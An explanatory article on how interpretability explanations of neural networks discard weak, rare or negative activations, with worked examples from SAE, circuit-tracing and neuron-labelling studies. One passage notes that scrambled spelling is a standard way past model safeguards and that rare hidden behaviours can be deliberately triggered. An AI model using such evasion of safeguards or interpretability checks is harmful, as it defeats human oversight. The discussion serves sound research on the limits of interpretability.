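# What explanations of neural networks miss when they keep only a component's strongest function

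## How do explanations of a network's parts decide what to leave out?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good, but it does not record what any one weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks to explain what the parts do and how they combine to produce behaviour. Their explanations are far smaller than the network. They typically describe what a part does when it is most active, keep the largest contributions to an output, and leave out the rest. Some researchers think the rest is mostly noise, while others suspect that it includes behaviour that appears only on rare inputs or on inputs designed to make the network fail.

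### What the explanations describe

A *unit* is any single part that an explanation describes, and its *activation* is the number it outputs on a given input. The simplest unit is a neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result. A neuron in a language model might output 8 on the word "blue", 0.5 on "sky" and 0 on "invoice". Another unit is the attention head, which carries information from one position in a text to another. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives the example of a head described as "active when the prompt has the phrase 'come and go'".

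Most current work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a transformer maintains a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

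Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what the layer's neurons add. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can list the contributions and sort them by size, and may then be tempted to keep only the largest.

A large contribution may not affect the network's output, so researchers also use *ablation*. They replace a part's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The resulting change in the network's output is the part's *causal effect*. If a model gives "Paris" a score of 12 as the next word, and ablating a certain head lowers it to 9, that head's causal effect on that input is 3.

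Single neurons often respond to several things that have nothing to do with one another. The usual explanation is *superposition*: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, as directions that overlap. Take five features in a flat plane, with their arrows evenly spread, 72 degrees apart. A signal of strength 1 along one arrow also reads as about 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring arrows, even though neither neighbour's concept is present. (Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.)

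A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a few directions out of a very large stock:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e$$

The directions $d_i$ are the *features*, and $f_i$ is how active each one is, which is zero for nearly all of them. The term $b$ is a constant, and $e$ is the *reconstruction error*, the part the features don't rebuild. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) decomposed the activity of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet this way, using up to 34 million features. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages.

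A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is supposed to carry out one task. The best-known example comes from the language model GPT-2 small completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

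### Where things drop out

Explanations first lose information when a researcher names a unit. The researcher runs a large body of text or images through the network, collects the inputs that activate the unit most, and looks for what they have in common. Since Bills and colleagues automated the procedure in 2023, a language model has usually done this last step, and Feldhus and Kopf point out that most methods for neurons give each neuron a single description. These methods use few examples. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one that draws 15 inputs from a unit's top 1,000, and cites earlier work in which using more than 5 to 10 top examples brought little improvement. For image networks, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, mention one popular method that uses 15 images, or 0.03% of the test set, and another that uses 100. In their example, neuron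 136 in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing but also, at lower activations, to dog-like animals, which its top 15 images would not reveal.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) show examples for each feature at activation levels from its maximum down towards zero, not only the strongest. They still report making numerous mistakes when they labelled arithmetic features from examples alone. For instance, they mistook a feature that detects the addition of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 for a feature that represents a sum ending in 5.

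The autoencoder next discards information by setting weak feature activations to zero. One common design keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest; Barez and colleagues report typical values of $k$ between 32 and 150. Another design learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any activation below it. Given activations of 9, 4, 3.9 and 0.2, the first rule with $k = 2$ drops the 3.9, while a threshold of 3 keeps it. Under the first rule, whether a feature stays active also depends on the other features, so an activation of 4 can be kept on one token but zeroed on another where $k$ other activations are larger.

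Explanations in terms of features also leave out the reconstruction error $e$. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues used fewer than 300 features on the average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the error could account for as much as 35%. Ameisen and colleagues, who use a relative of the sparse autoencoder to draw diagrams of a model's computation, at least show the error, as "error nodes" that feed into other nodes but have no traceable cause themselves. They could usually find an interesting mechanism anyway, but not for a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They suggest that the prompt was too unlike typical text for their features to fit it. This is a single example, but scrambled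 spelling is a standard way to try to get past a model's safeguards.

Researchers then prune what remains. Barez and colleagues describe an automatic method called ACDC, in which a program works backwards from the output, replaces the signal on one connection at a time, and deletes the connection if the output score changes by less than a fixed threshold. Faster methods estimate all the effects at once and keep the connections with the highest estimates. To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers combine the scores across many inputs to remove the quirks of single examples.

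Ameisen and colleagues instead draw a separate graph for each prompt. They rank the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output, and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections, and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. On one prompt about an acronym, graphs of 236, 55 and 27 nodes scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58 on their measure of completeness. These scores show no natural cutoff, and the researchers call their thresholds arbitrary. Later papers use similar thresholds. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features behind 80% of the effect on the output and the connections behind 95%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also makes an earlier cut, tracing only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes,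 on the grounds that the others are "unlikely to be important" and that bigger graphs fit poorly in memory.

### Three meanings of "weak"

People call a part weak when its activation is small, when its average effect on the output is small, or when it is rarely active. These are different properties, and a part can have any one of them without the others. Here are three imaginary units:

| Unit | Activation when active | How often active | Effect when active | Average effect |
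|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | half of inputs | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.5 | half of inputs | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| R | 12 | 1 input in 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.004 |

Ranking by activation gives R, P, Q, and ranking by average effect gives the reverse. P activates strongly and often, but hardly anything downstream uses it. Q activates weakly, but later layers multiply its signal by large weights. R does nothing on 999 inputs out of 1,000, and on the remaining one it has twice the effect of Q.

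Real networks have the same gaps, though they are less clear-cut. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, a feature's influence through the graph predicted the change in the output better than the size of its activation did. A feature can matter even when its activation is zero. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later Anthropic model, they found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about something the model knows. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a graph of active features leaves them out by default.

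A feature that responds to something rare may never fire during a test, which makes it look the same as a feature that does not work. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as "dead" if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead by this definition. Most of these are probably failures of training, and the researchers expected better training to reduce their number. But a feature for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would also have about a 90% chance of being counted as dead.

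Averages can also hide a strong effect when positive and negative effects cancel out. A part that raises a score by 3 on half of all inputs and lowers it by 3 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Many methods prevent this by taking absolute values before averaging, but a strong effect that occurs on few inputs can still have a small average.

### One component with two jobs

Suppose a component does two things. Job A shifts an output score by 2.0 on 30% of inputs. Job B shifts it by 6.0 on 1 input in 10,000. The average effects are

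$$A: 2.0 \times 0.30 = 0.6 \qquad B: 6.0 \times 0.0001 = 0.0006$$

By this measure, A is a thousand times as important as B, although B is three times as strong when it acts. Any cutoff between 0.0006 and 0.6 keeps A and discards B. A rule that keeps 99% of the combined effect also discards B, because A alone supplies 99.9% of it. The explanation still includes the component and describes A, so the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

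Researchers will also quite likely never see B. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10%, chance of containing at least one case. Even if it contains exactly one, B's average is 0.006, a hundredth of A's. A researcher would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of catching a single case, and a larger sample makes B easier to find but doesn't raise its true average. In a service that handles a million requests a day, B would occur about a hundred times daily. The rate of 1 in 10,000 also assumes that inputs arrive at random, and someone who has discovered what triggers B can make every request a case of it.

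The measure matters as much as the sample. If B's cases also produce the component's highest activations, a search for top-activating examples over a large enough dataset will find B and miss A, which is the opposite mistake. If they produce middling activations, the search will miss B however large the dataset is. A graph for a single prompt involves no averaging, so the 6.0 would probably stand out on a prompt that triggers B. But someone has to choose that prompt, and they have little reason to unless they already suspect B.

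### Why compress at all, and the case that the rest is noise

An explanation that kept everything would be as hard to follow as the network. Ameisen and colleagues report that their graphs can reach millions of connections even for short prompts, and that a pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, too much to take in at once. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the head of the output distribution, meaning the model's most likely next words. That may be enough to explain why a model said "Paris", but it is less reassuring for someone who worries about unlikely outputs.

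Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and acknowledge that components outside it may handle edge cases. The opposing hypothesis is that most of what explanations discard has no function. Superposition gives a reason to expect this. In the plane with five arrows, a reading of 0.31 on an arrow could be spillover from a neighbouring arrow, which is safe to discard, or a real but faint signal. A threshold of 0.4 would remove both.

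Ameisen and colleagues found some evidence of spillover on a large scale. They computed the fixed connection strengths between pairs of features, then checked which pairs were ever active together on about 150 million tokens. Many never were, even among the strongest positive connections, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. A connection between two features that are never active together probably has no effect, so these weights look like by-products of fitting too many features into too few dimensions. The researchers call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample may have missed the tokens on which the connections matter.

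Templeton and colleagues make the corresponding case for activations. They expect very weak activations to be "not especially meaningful", and hold that the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. In support, they report that rounding activations below a threshold down to zero can make features more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. This is decent evidence about ordinary text. But the reconstruction error is an average over such text, and it measures how far a vector has moved, not how that change affects later layers. A few of the rounded activations could have mattered a great deal on a few inputs, and the result would have looked much the same.

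## What does a unit do when it is only weakly active?

Top-activating examples would be enough to explain a unit if its weak activations did very little. Oikarinen and Weng tested this in ResNet-50, the image classifier that contains the snow-and-dogs neuron 136. They studied its *channels*, which are filters that the network applies at every position in an image. Each channel produces a grid of numbers, and they used the grid's average as the channel's activation. They set each channel's output to zero in turn and recorded how the network's answers changed on the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of 50,000 labelled photographs.

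### How much of the effect comes from the top

For channel $k$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they define the channel's *impact* as

$$I_k(x,y) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x,y) - \Delta L_k(x,y)}{2}$$

The first term is 1 if the network gets the image right only with the channel, −1 if it gets the image right only without it, and 0 otherwise; this value is then divided by the number of images the intact network gets right. The second term is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss over all images. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. A positive impact means the channel helped.

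*Top Impact* is the share of a channel's total impact that comes from the images that activate it most. With $N$ images, sorted so that $x_{(1)}$ activates the channel most strongly, the Top Impact of the highest fraction $\beta$ is

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)}, y_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |I_k(x_j, y_j)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would carry 10% of the impact. These are the averages that Oikarinen and Weng found:

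| Images counted, strongest first | All layers | First layer | Last block of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% | 0.054% | 0.319% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.52% | 0.319% | 2.01% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 2.74% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

By this measure, a method that uses only a channel's top 15 images covers about a quarter of one percent of what the channel does. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the impact is "distributed quite evenly across all inputs".

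The impact is spread unevenly across images. The top 100 account for 1.52% of it but make up only 0.2% of the images, so on average each has about 7.6 times the impact of the average image, and about 17 times that of the average image in the bottom half. In the last block, where most people look for recognisable concepts, those ratios are about 10 and 32. The top images account for a small share of the total mainly because there are so few of them. Someone with time to look at only 100 images would still do better with the top 100 than with a random 100.

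The absolute values in the formula also let small random effects add up. Suppose a channel has a real effect of size 1 on 100 images, and on the other 49,900 it changes the output by 0.01, up or down at random. The small changes add up to 499, so the 100 images get a Top Impact of 100/599, or about 17%, even though the channel has no systematic effect on the rest. Keeping the signs would make the random changes mostly cancel, leaving a sum of around 2, but real effects of opposite sign would cancel too. Also, if a channel outputs roughly the same number on every image, later layers may rely on that constant, and setting the channel to zero will disturb images that have nothing to do with what it detects. Top Impact therefore probably overstates how much function lies outside the top images, though it's hard to say by how much.

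A low Top Impact also doesn't mean that a description is wrong, because the weaker inputs may resemble the stronger ones. If a channel's top 15 images all show snow, and so do the next 5,000, then "snow" is a good description even though the 15 images carry little of the impact.

### What the weaker inputs look like

Neuron 136 apparently responds to different things when it is weakly and strongly active. Oikarinen and Weng divided its activations into eight equal bands between zero and the maximum, and found snowmobiles, skis and sleds in the high bands and dog-like animals in the lower ones. The two roles may be less separate than they look, because ImageNet includes several breeds of sled dog, which people like to photograph in snow. Neuron 140, in the same block, is a milder case. It responds to birds at almost every level, but to different kinds of bird at different levels.

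These two neurons were hand-picked. In a broader test, Oikarinen and Weng took labels from three methods that use only the strongest activations, and used them to predict each neuron's activation on images that played no part in making the labels. Across the last block of ResNet-50, the predictions had average correlations of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.19 with the real activations, where 1 would be perfect. They acknowledge that the labels may not be the only cause of these low correlations. The second model they used to turn each label into predictions could also contribute, as could neurons that have no simple description. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

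People also do badly on the weaker inputs. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed online workers nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then asked which of two new images activates it more. Across nine vision models, workers were right about 80% of the time when the new images came from the two extremes of the unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers kept the same example images but drew the new images from less extreme points, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped drastically even at that first step. When the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Units that were easy to understand at the extremes were not reliably easy to understand at less extreme points.

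Zimmermann and colleagues' result is better evidence that people overestimate how well they understand a unit than that the unit has a second function at lower activations. The two new images become more alike as they are drawn from less extreme activations, so the choice would get harder even if the unit detected one thing throughout. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that the activations form a single smooth hump with no separate cluster at the top, which gives little reason to expect a sudden change of function there.

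In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "street OR car", whose labelled regions in a set of photographs best matched the regions where the unit's activation fell in that range. One unit in the image classifier ResNet-18 responds to streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

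La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of 128 units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere across five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), found 31% when they considered only the highest activations. But checking five ranges gives five chances to find unrelated concepts. If each range independently had a 31% chance, about 84% of units would show them at least once ($1 - 0.69^5$). The higher figure could therefore arise even if weak activations were no messier than strong ones, as long as the two differed. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that judging which concepts are unrelated is subjective.

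The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that the weakest activations are noise. In the lowest range, 93% of units received vague labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which apply to nearly every photograph. The figure was 37% in the second range and about zero in the top three. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, they got labels of this kind in every range. This suggests that a unit's weakest activations often carry no particular concept, or at least none in the researchers' vocabulary. The middle ranges do carry recognisable concepts, and a top-examples method misses these too.

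### Below zero

ResNet-18 sets negative values to zero, but La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of another classifier, DenseNet-161, that lets them through. In that layer, 95% of units had vague labels in the middle range, around zero, while only 5% had them in either the most positive or the most negative range. In such a network, a value far below zero can therefore be as informative as one far above it.

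Something similar seems to happen in language models. The sum of a neuron's weighted inputs is called its *pre-activation*, and a function turns that sum into the neuron's output. Many older networks use one that changes every negative sum to zero, but most current language models use smoother ones, such as

$$\text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A sum of 5 gives an output of 4.97, a sum of −1 gives −0.27, and a sum of −5 gives −0.03. Negative outputs never fall below about −0.28, so they are always weak, and a search for top-activating examples never finds them.

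Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether negative pre-activations matter. In each layer, they picked the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve, then set the negative values to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. For comparison, they did the same to a random 1% of neurons and to a much larger group of the most ordinary neurons (20% to 50% of each layer, depending on the model), chosen so that overall text prediction worsened by the same amount. They then measured how often each model, given two nearly identical sentences, assigned the grammatical one the higher probability; guessing would score 50%.

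| Model | Unchanged | 1% most unusual neurons | Many ordinary neurons | 1% random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

In Llama and Mistral, removing the weak negative signals from an unusual 1% of neurons took grammatical judgement most of the way down to guessing. Making the change to many ordinary neurons hurt grammatical judgement less, but did more harm on eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge. In Llama, it raised the average error on those tests by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the unusual 1%. This difference rules out the simplest objection, that a damaged model is worse at everything, and random noise would not produce such specific damage.

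Kong and colleagues also describe how one of these neurons, neuron 5176 in the small open language model Pythia 1.4B, gives very different pre-activations to words with similar internal representations, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs it separates most, both pre-activations are negative. The activation function then brings the more negative one almost to zero but leaves the other slightly below zero, so later layers can still tell the two words apart. A description of the neuron's strongest positive activations would leave this out.

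The effect was much smaller in Qwen and less specific to grammar. On a second grammar test, which covers a wider range of constructions, Llama's score fell only from 81.2% to 77.5%. The result also doesn't apply to weak signals in general, because the researchers looked for unusual neurons, and the same change to a random 1% of neurons did almost nothing.

### When the "top" depends on the text

What a language model's unit seems to mean can change with the collection of text used to study it. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied an influential early language model. Neuron 221, for example, appeared to encode one simple concept in its top-activating sentences from one dataset and a different concept in those from another. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Random combinations of neurons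 also seemed to encode simple concepts, so a coherent set of top examples is not good evidence that someone has found a real unit.

Part of the explanation is that an ordinary dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The activation ranges of a neuron's top ten sentences overlapped between datasets only 38% of the time. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 4 on its top sentences from a collection of questions and 9 on its top sentences from Wikipedia. A researcher who has only the questions will name the neuron after what it does at 4, while one who has only Wikipedia will treat 4 as a weak activation and never look at it. Both follow the same procedure correctly but describe different parts of the neuron's range.

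Some neurons may be less prone to this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) concentrates on neurons that promote one particular next word, because such a neuron should do the same thing wherever that word fits. The examples that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two sections of a varied text collection, which is some evidence for this. However, the researchers left activations below the maximum for later work, and they accept that the illusion could still arise for a neuron that reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

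Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that when a neuron has several meanings, they often correspond to different levels of activation. They recorded neurons in several language models as the models sorted text into categories, such as news articles into world, sports, business and technology. For a given neuron and category, the activations roughly follow a bell curve, and in the neurons most active for a category, the curves for different categories overlap little. In Llama-3.2-3B, neuron 1525 is mainly a technology neuron. Articles near the middle of its technology range are about microprocessors, those at the upper end lean towards business (subscription plans, for example), and those at the lower end lean towards sports and world news.

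To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one category while leaving the others intact. They computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each neuron's activation on the category, then set the neuron to zero only when its activation fell between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. In GPT-2, trained to sort the news articles, this lowered accuracy on the target category by 85 points and on the other categories by 6. Setting the same neurons to zero regardless of their activation lowered accuracy by 87 points on the target category and 16 on the others. Much of what these neurons contribute to other categories therefore comes from activations outside the target's range, and switching off a whole neuron to remove its best-known function removes that contribution too.

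Still, the separation is far from clean. The same procedure in Llama lowered accuracy on the other categories by 48 points, compared with 66 for removing the neurons completely, and some of that advantage must come from zeroing fewer activations. Neurons that are less active for a category show much more overlap between categories, as do all neurons in the early layers. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports less separation overall. A neuron's highest activations are the least mixed, but below them its concepts overlap across levels instead of each occupying its own. If that is typical, examining every level of a neuron separately would still reveal unrelated concepts mixed within each level.

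### Attention heads with several jobs

When an explanation of an attention head misses a function, the usual reason is that researchers studied the head on only one kind of text. A head may do one thing on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink, and another on computer code. *Polysemantic Attention Head in a 4-Layer Transformer* (Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim, 2023) describes a head in a small language model that does seemingly unrelated jobs in different contexts. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. They judged each head by the few autoencoder features most closely tied to it, so they could have missed minor roles in heads that appeared to have only one.

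A single function accounts for most of the effect of at least one well-studied head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined a head in GPT-2 small that had puzzled earlier researchers because it lowers the score of the correct name in the Mary and John sentences. The head does this to words in general. When earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head makes that word less likely, which stops the model from copying too readily. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect when tested on ordinary web text like GPT-2's training data, not only on sentences written for the purpose.

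This test on ordinary text is a far better basis for saying "this head does one thing" than a set of striking examples. It leaves 23.1% of the effect unexplained, which could be a second function, or the same function carried out in ways the researchers' simplified version didn't capture. The test also provides little evidence about how the head behaves on kinds of text that almost never appear in the sample.

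### Weak activations of learned features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve the problem of units with several meanings, but their features can still be less specific when weakly active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a feature that responds to Arabic script in a one-layer language model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those on which the feature was active. The share was 98% when the feature was strongly active (above 5), but only 25% when it was barely active.

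Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, so a faint activation is some evidence of Arabic. But at that level the label "Arabic script" is wrong three times out of four. The percentages don't show whether the other activations are spillover or a real signal, because they measure when the feature is active, not how later layers use it.

A feature can also go with the same prediction whether it is weakly or strongly active. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that plots a classifier's predictions against how active a feature is. In one example, the feature responds to sports statistics in news articles, and the classifier gives "sports" a high probability at both weak and strong activations. This too is a correlation. An article with sports statistics has plenty of other signs that it is about sports, so the classifier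 might predict "sports" even without the feature's weak activation.

Haider and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they extended their range-based removal from neurons to autoencoder features. Zeroing a feature only within a category's range harmed that category about as much as removing the feature completely, but did less harm to other categories and to the model's general ability to predict text. So at least some features are useful at activation levels that a description of their main role doesn't cover.

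Removing weak activations generally seems to do less damage than removing strong ones. Even for the unusual neurons of Kong and colleagues, zeroing the positive pre-activations did more damage than zeroing the negative ones. But damage can be compared per activation or in total, and the results can differ. Suppose a feature is strongly active on 100 tokens with an effect of 1 on each, and weakly active on 10,000 tokens with an effect of 0.02 on each. A strong activation then has fifty times the effect of a weak one, but the weak ones have twice the total effect. The Top Impact figures show the same pattern, though some of the weak activations' total effect is probably noise.

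Weak activations also matter when features combine. Suppose a later feature adds the activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature and a positive sentiment feature, and responds to an enthusiastic postcard from San Francisco. Someone who knows only what a strong Golden Gate activation means can explain the response when that feature contributes most of the total, but not when it is weakly active and most of the total comes from sentiment.

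Removing weak activations may hurt a model more when it has to make a finer distinction. In the Mary and John sentence, the few strongest features on each name might be enough to tell a woman's name from a man's. If the two people are Mary and Martha, those features could be nearly the same for both, and the model might need the weaker ones to choose correctly. Averaging performance over ordinary text would mostly hide this damage, because most sentences don't depend on such a small difference.

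## How can a small activation have a large effect?

Later layers rescale a unit's activation, multiply it by weights, add it to other signals and compare the total with thresholds. Any of these steps can turn a small activation into a large change in the model's output. The steps leave different evidence, so each needs its own test.

### Normalisation can restore a weak signal

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build language models with neurons that are easier to understand. They used a new activation function, SoLU, which weakens a neuron's output when other neurons in the same layer are more active:

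$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

An activation much larger than the others keeps nearly all of its value, while a signal spread over many neurons shrinks. This should make the network more likely to represent each important feature with its own neuron.

By itself, SoLU made a model perform only as well as an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after it. This standard operation subtracts the mean $m$ of a vector's values and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

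$$\text{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - m}{s} + \beta_i$$

Training sets the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$. With a gain of 1 and no bias, the two steps have these effects on a layer of four neurons:

| Step | One strong neuron | Signal spread over four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1.00, −1.00, 1.00, −1.00) |

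After SoLU, the larger peak is 8.6 times the smaller one. After LayerNorm, it is only 1.7 times as large, and the spread-out signal has returned to exactly its values before SoLU. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the values before LayerNorm, where 0.44 is easy to dismiss beside 3.79, but the rest of the network receives the values after LayerNorm.

The SoLU neurons did look easier to interpret. Some of the researchers spent a minute or two looking at each neuron's top-activating examples, without knowing which model the neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible single meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%.

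Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU had hidden some features while making others clearer. They proposed that features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, while the rest are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no strong neuron is active, because LayerNorm then scales them up.

To check this, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about body parts. He sorted about 1,000 examples by whether they fitted that description. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and he was not blinded, though the researchers found the effect too striking to dismiss. It shows that LayerNorm enlarges unrelated signals, but not that later layers use them. The poor performance without LayerNorm suggests that they do, but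 LayerNorm may have helped only by making training easier, which is why the researchers first added it.

A better test would zero the same weakly active neurons on two sets of inputs, one where another neuron in the layer is strongly active and one where no neuron is. If the two-tier hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should get much worse on the second set than on the first.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by the examples that activate them most. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models optimised to have clean strong activations.

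SoLU was an experiment, but nearly all transformer language models normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it. Normalising divides each contribution by the standard deviation of the whole stream, so a contribution of 1 becomes 0.5 when the standard deviation is 2, and 0.1 when it is 10. Researchers often hold this divisor fixed when they list the contributions to an output, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their graphs. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this causes for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. On average, the estimates of the heads' direct effects on the correct token's score were off by 49% of the average effect.

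Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, replacing the divisor with a constant in one place at a time. This brought the error to zero and barely harmed the models' predictions on ordinary text. But the largest model, GPT-2 XL, failed badly on 3 of 10,000 samples, which contained combinations of tokens that were missing from the fine-tuning data. Its average loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) rose from 2.44 to 130, while the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of fine-tuning had an average loss of 2.47. LayerNorm therefore seems to have protected the model on a few rare inputs while making little difference on the rest, although the smaller models without it didn't fail nearly as badly.

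### Small activations in sensitive directions

For small changes, the effect of an activation $a$ on an output $y$ is roughly the change in the activation times the output's sensitivity to it:

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\,\Delta a$$

Some of these sensitivities are easy to calculate at the end of a transformer, where the *unembedding* matrix turns the final residual-stream vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a gain $\sigma_j$. If the vector's variance along direction $j$ is $v_j$, that direction contributes $\sigma_j^2 v_j$ to the variance of the logits.

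Suppose one direction has a gain of 10 and a variance of 0.25, and another has a gain of 1 and a variance of 9. The first accounts for less than 3% of their combined variance in the activations but 74% of their combined variance in the logits (25 out of 34). A sparse autoencoder could omit the first direction and still explain 97% of the variance in the activations.

In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied how these gains affect what autoencoders learn. If one direction has a gain of 100 and another has a gain of 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error in the logits as an equal error along the second. In the three small language models they tested, the largest gain was 14 to 79 times the smallest. They trained some autoencoders on the logits and others on the same information with the gains removed. The autoencoders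 trained without the gains reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity, and those trained on the logits reconstructed the logits better in 17.

An autoencoder can therefore preserve more of the activations but less of what determines the output. Here, removing the gains lowered the explained variance of the logits modestly, by an average of 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In a smaller experiment, longer training reduced a gap between the two kinds of autoencoder from about 2 percentage points to 0.2.

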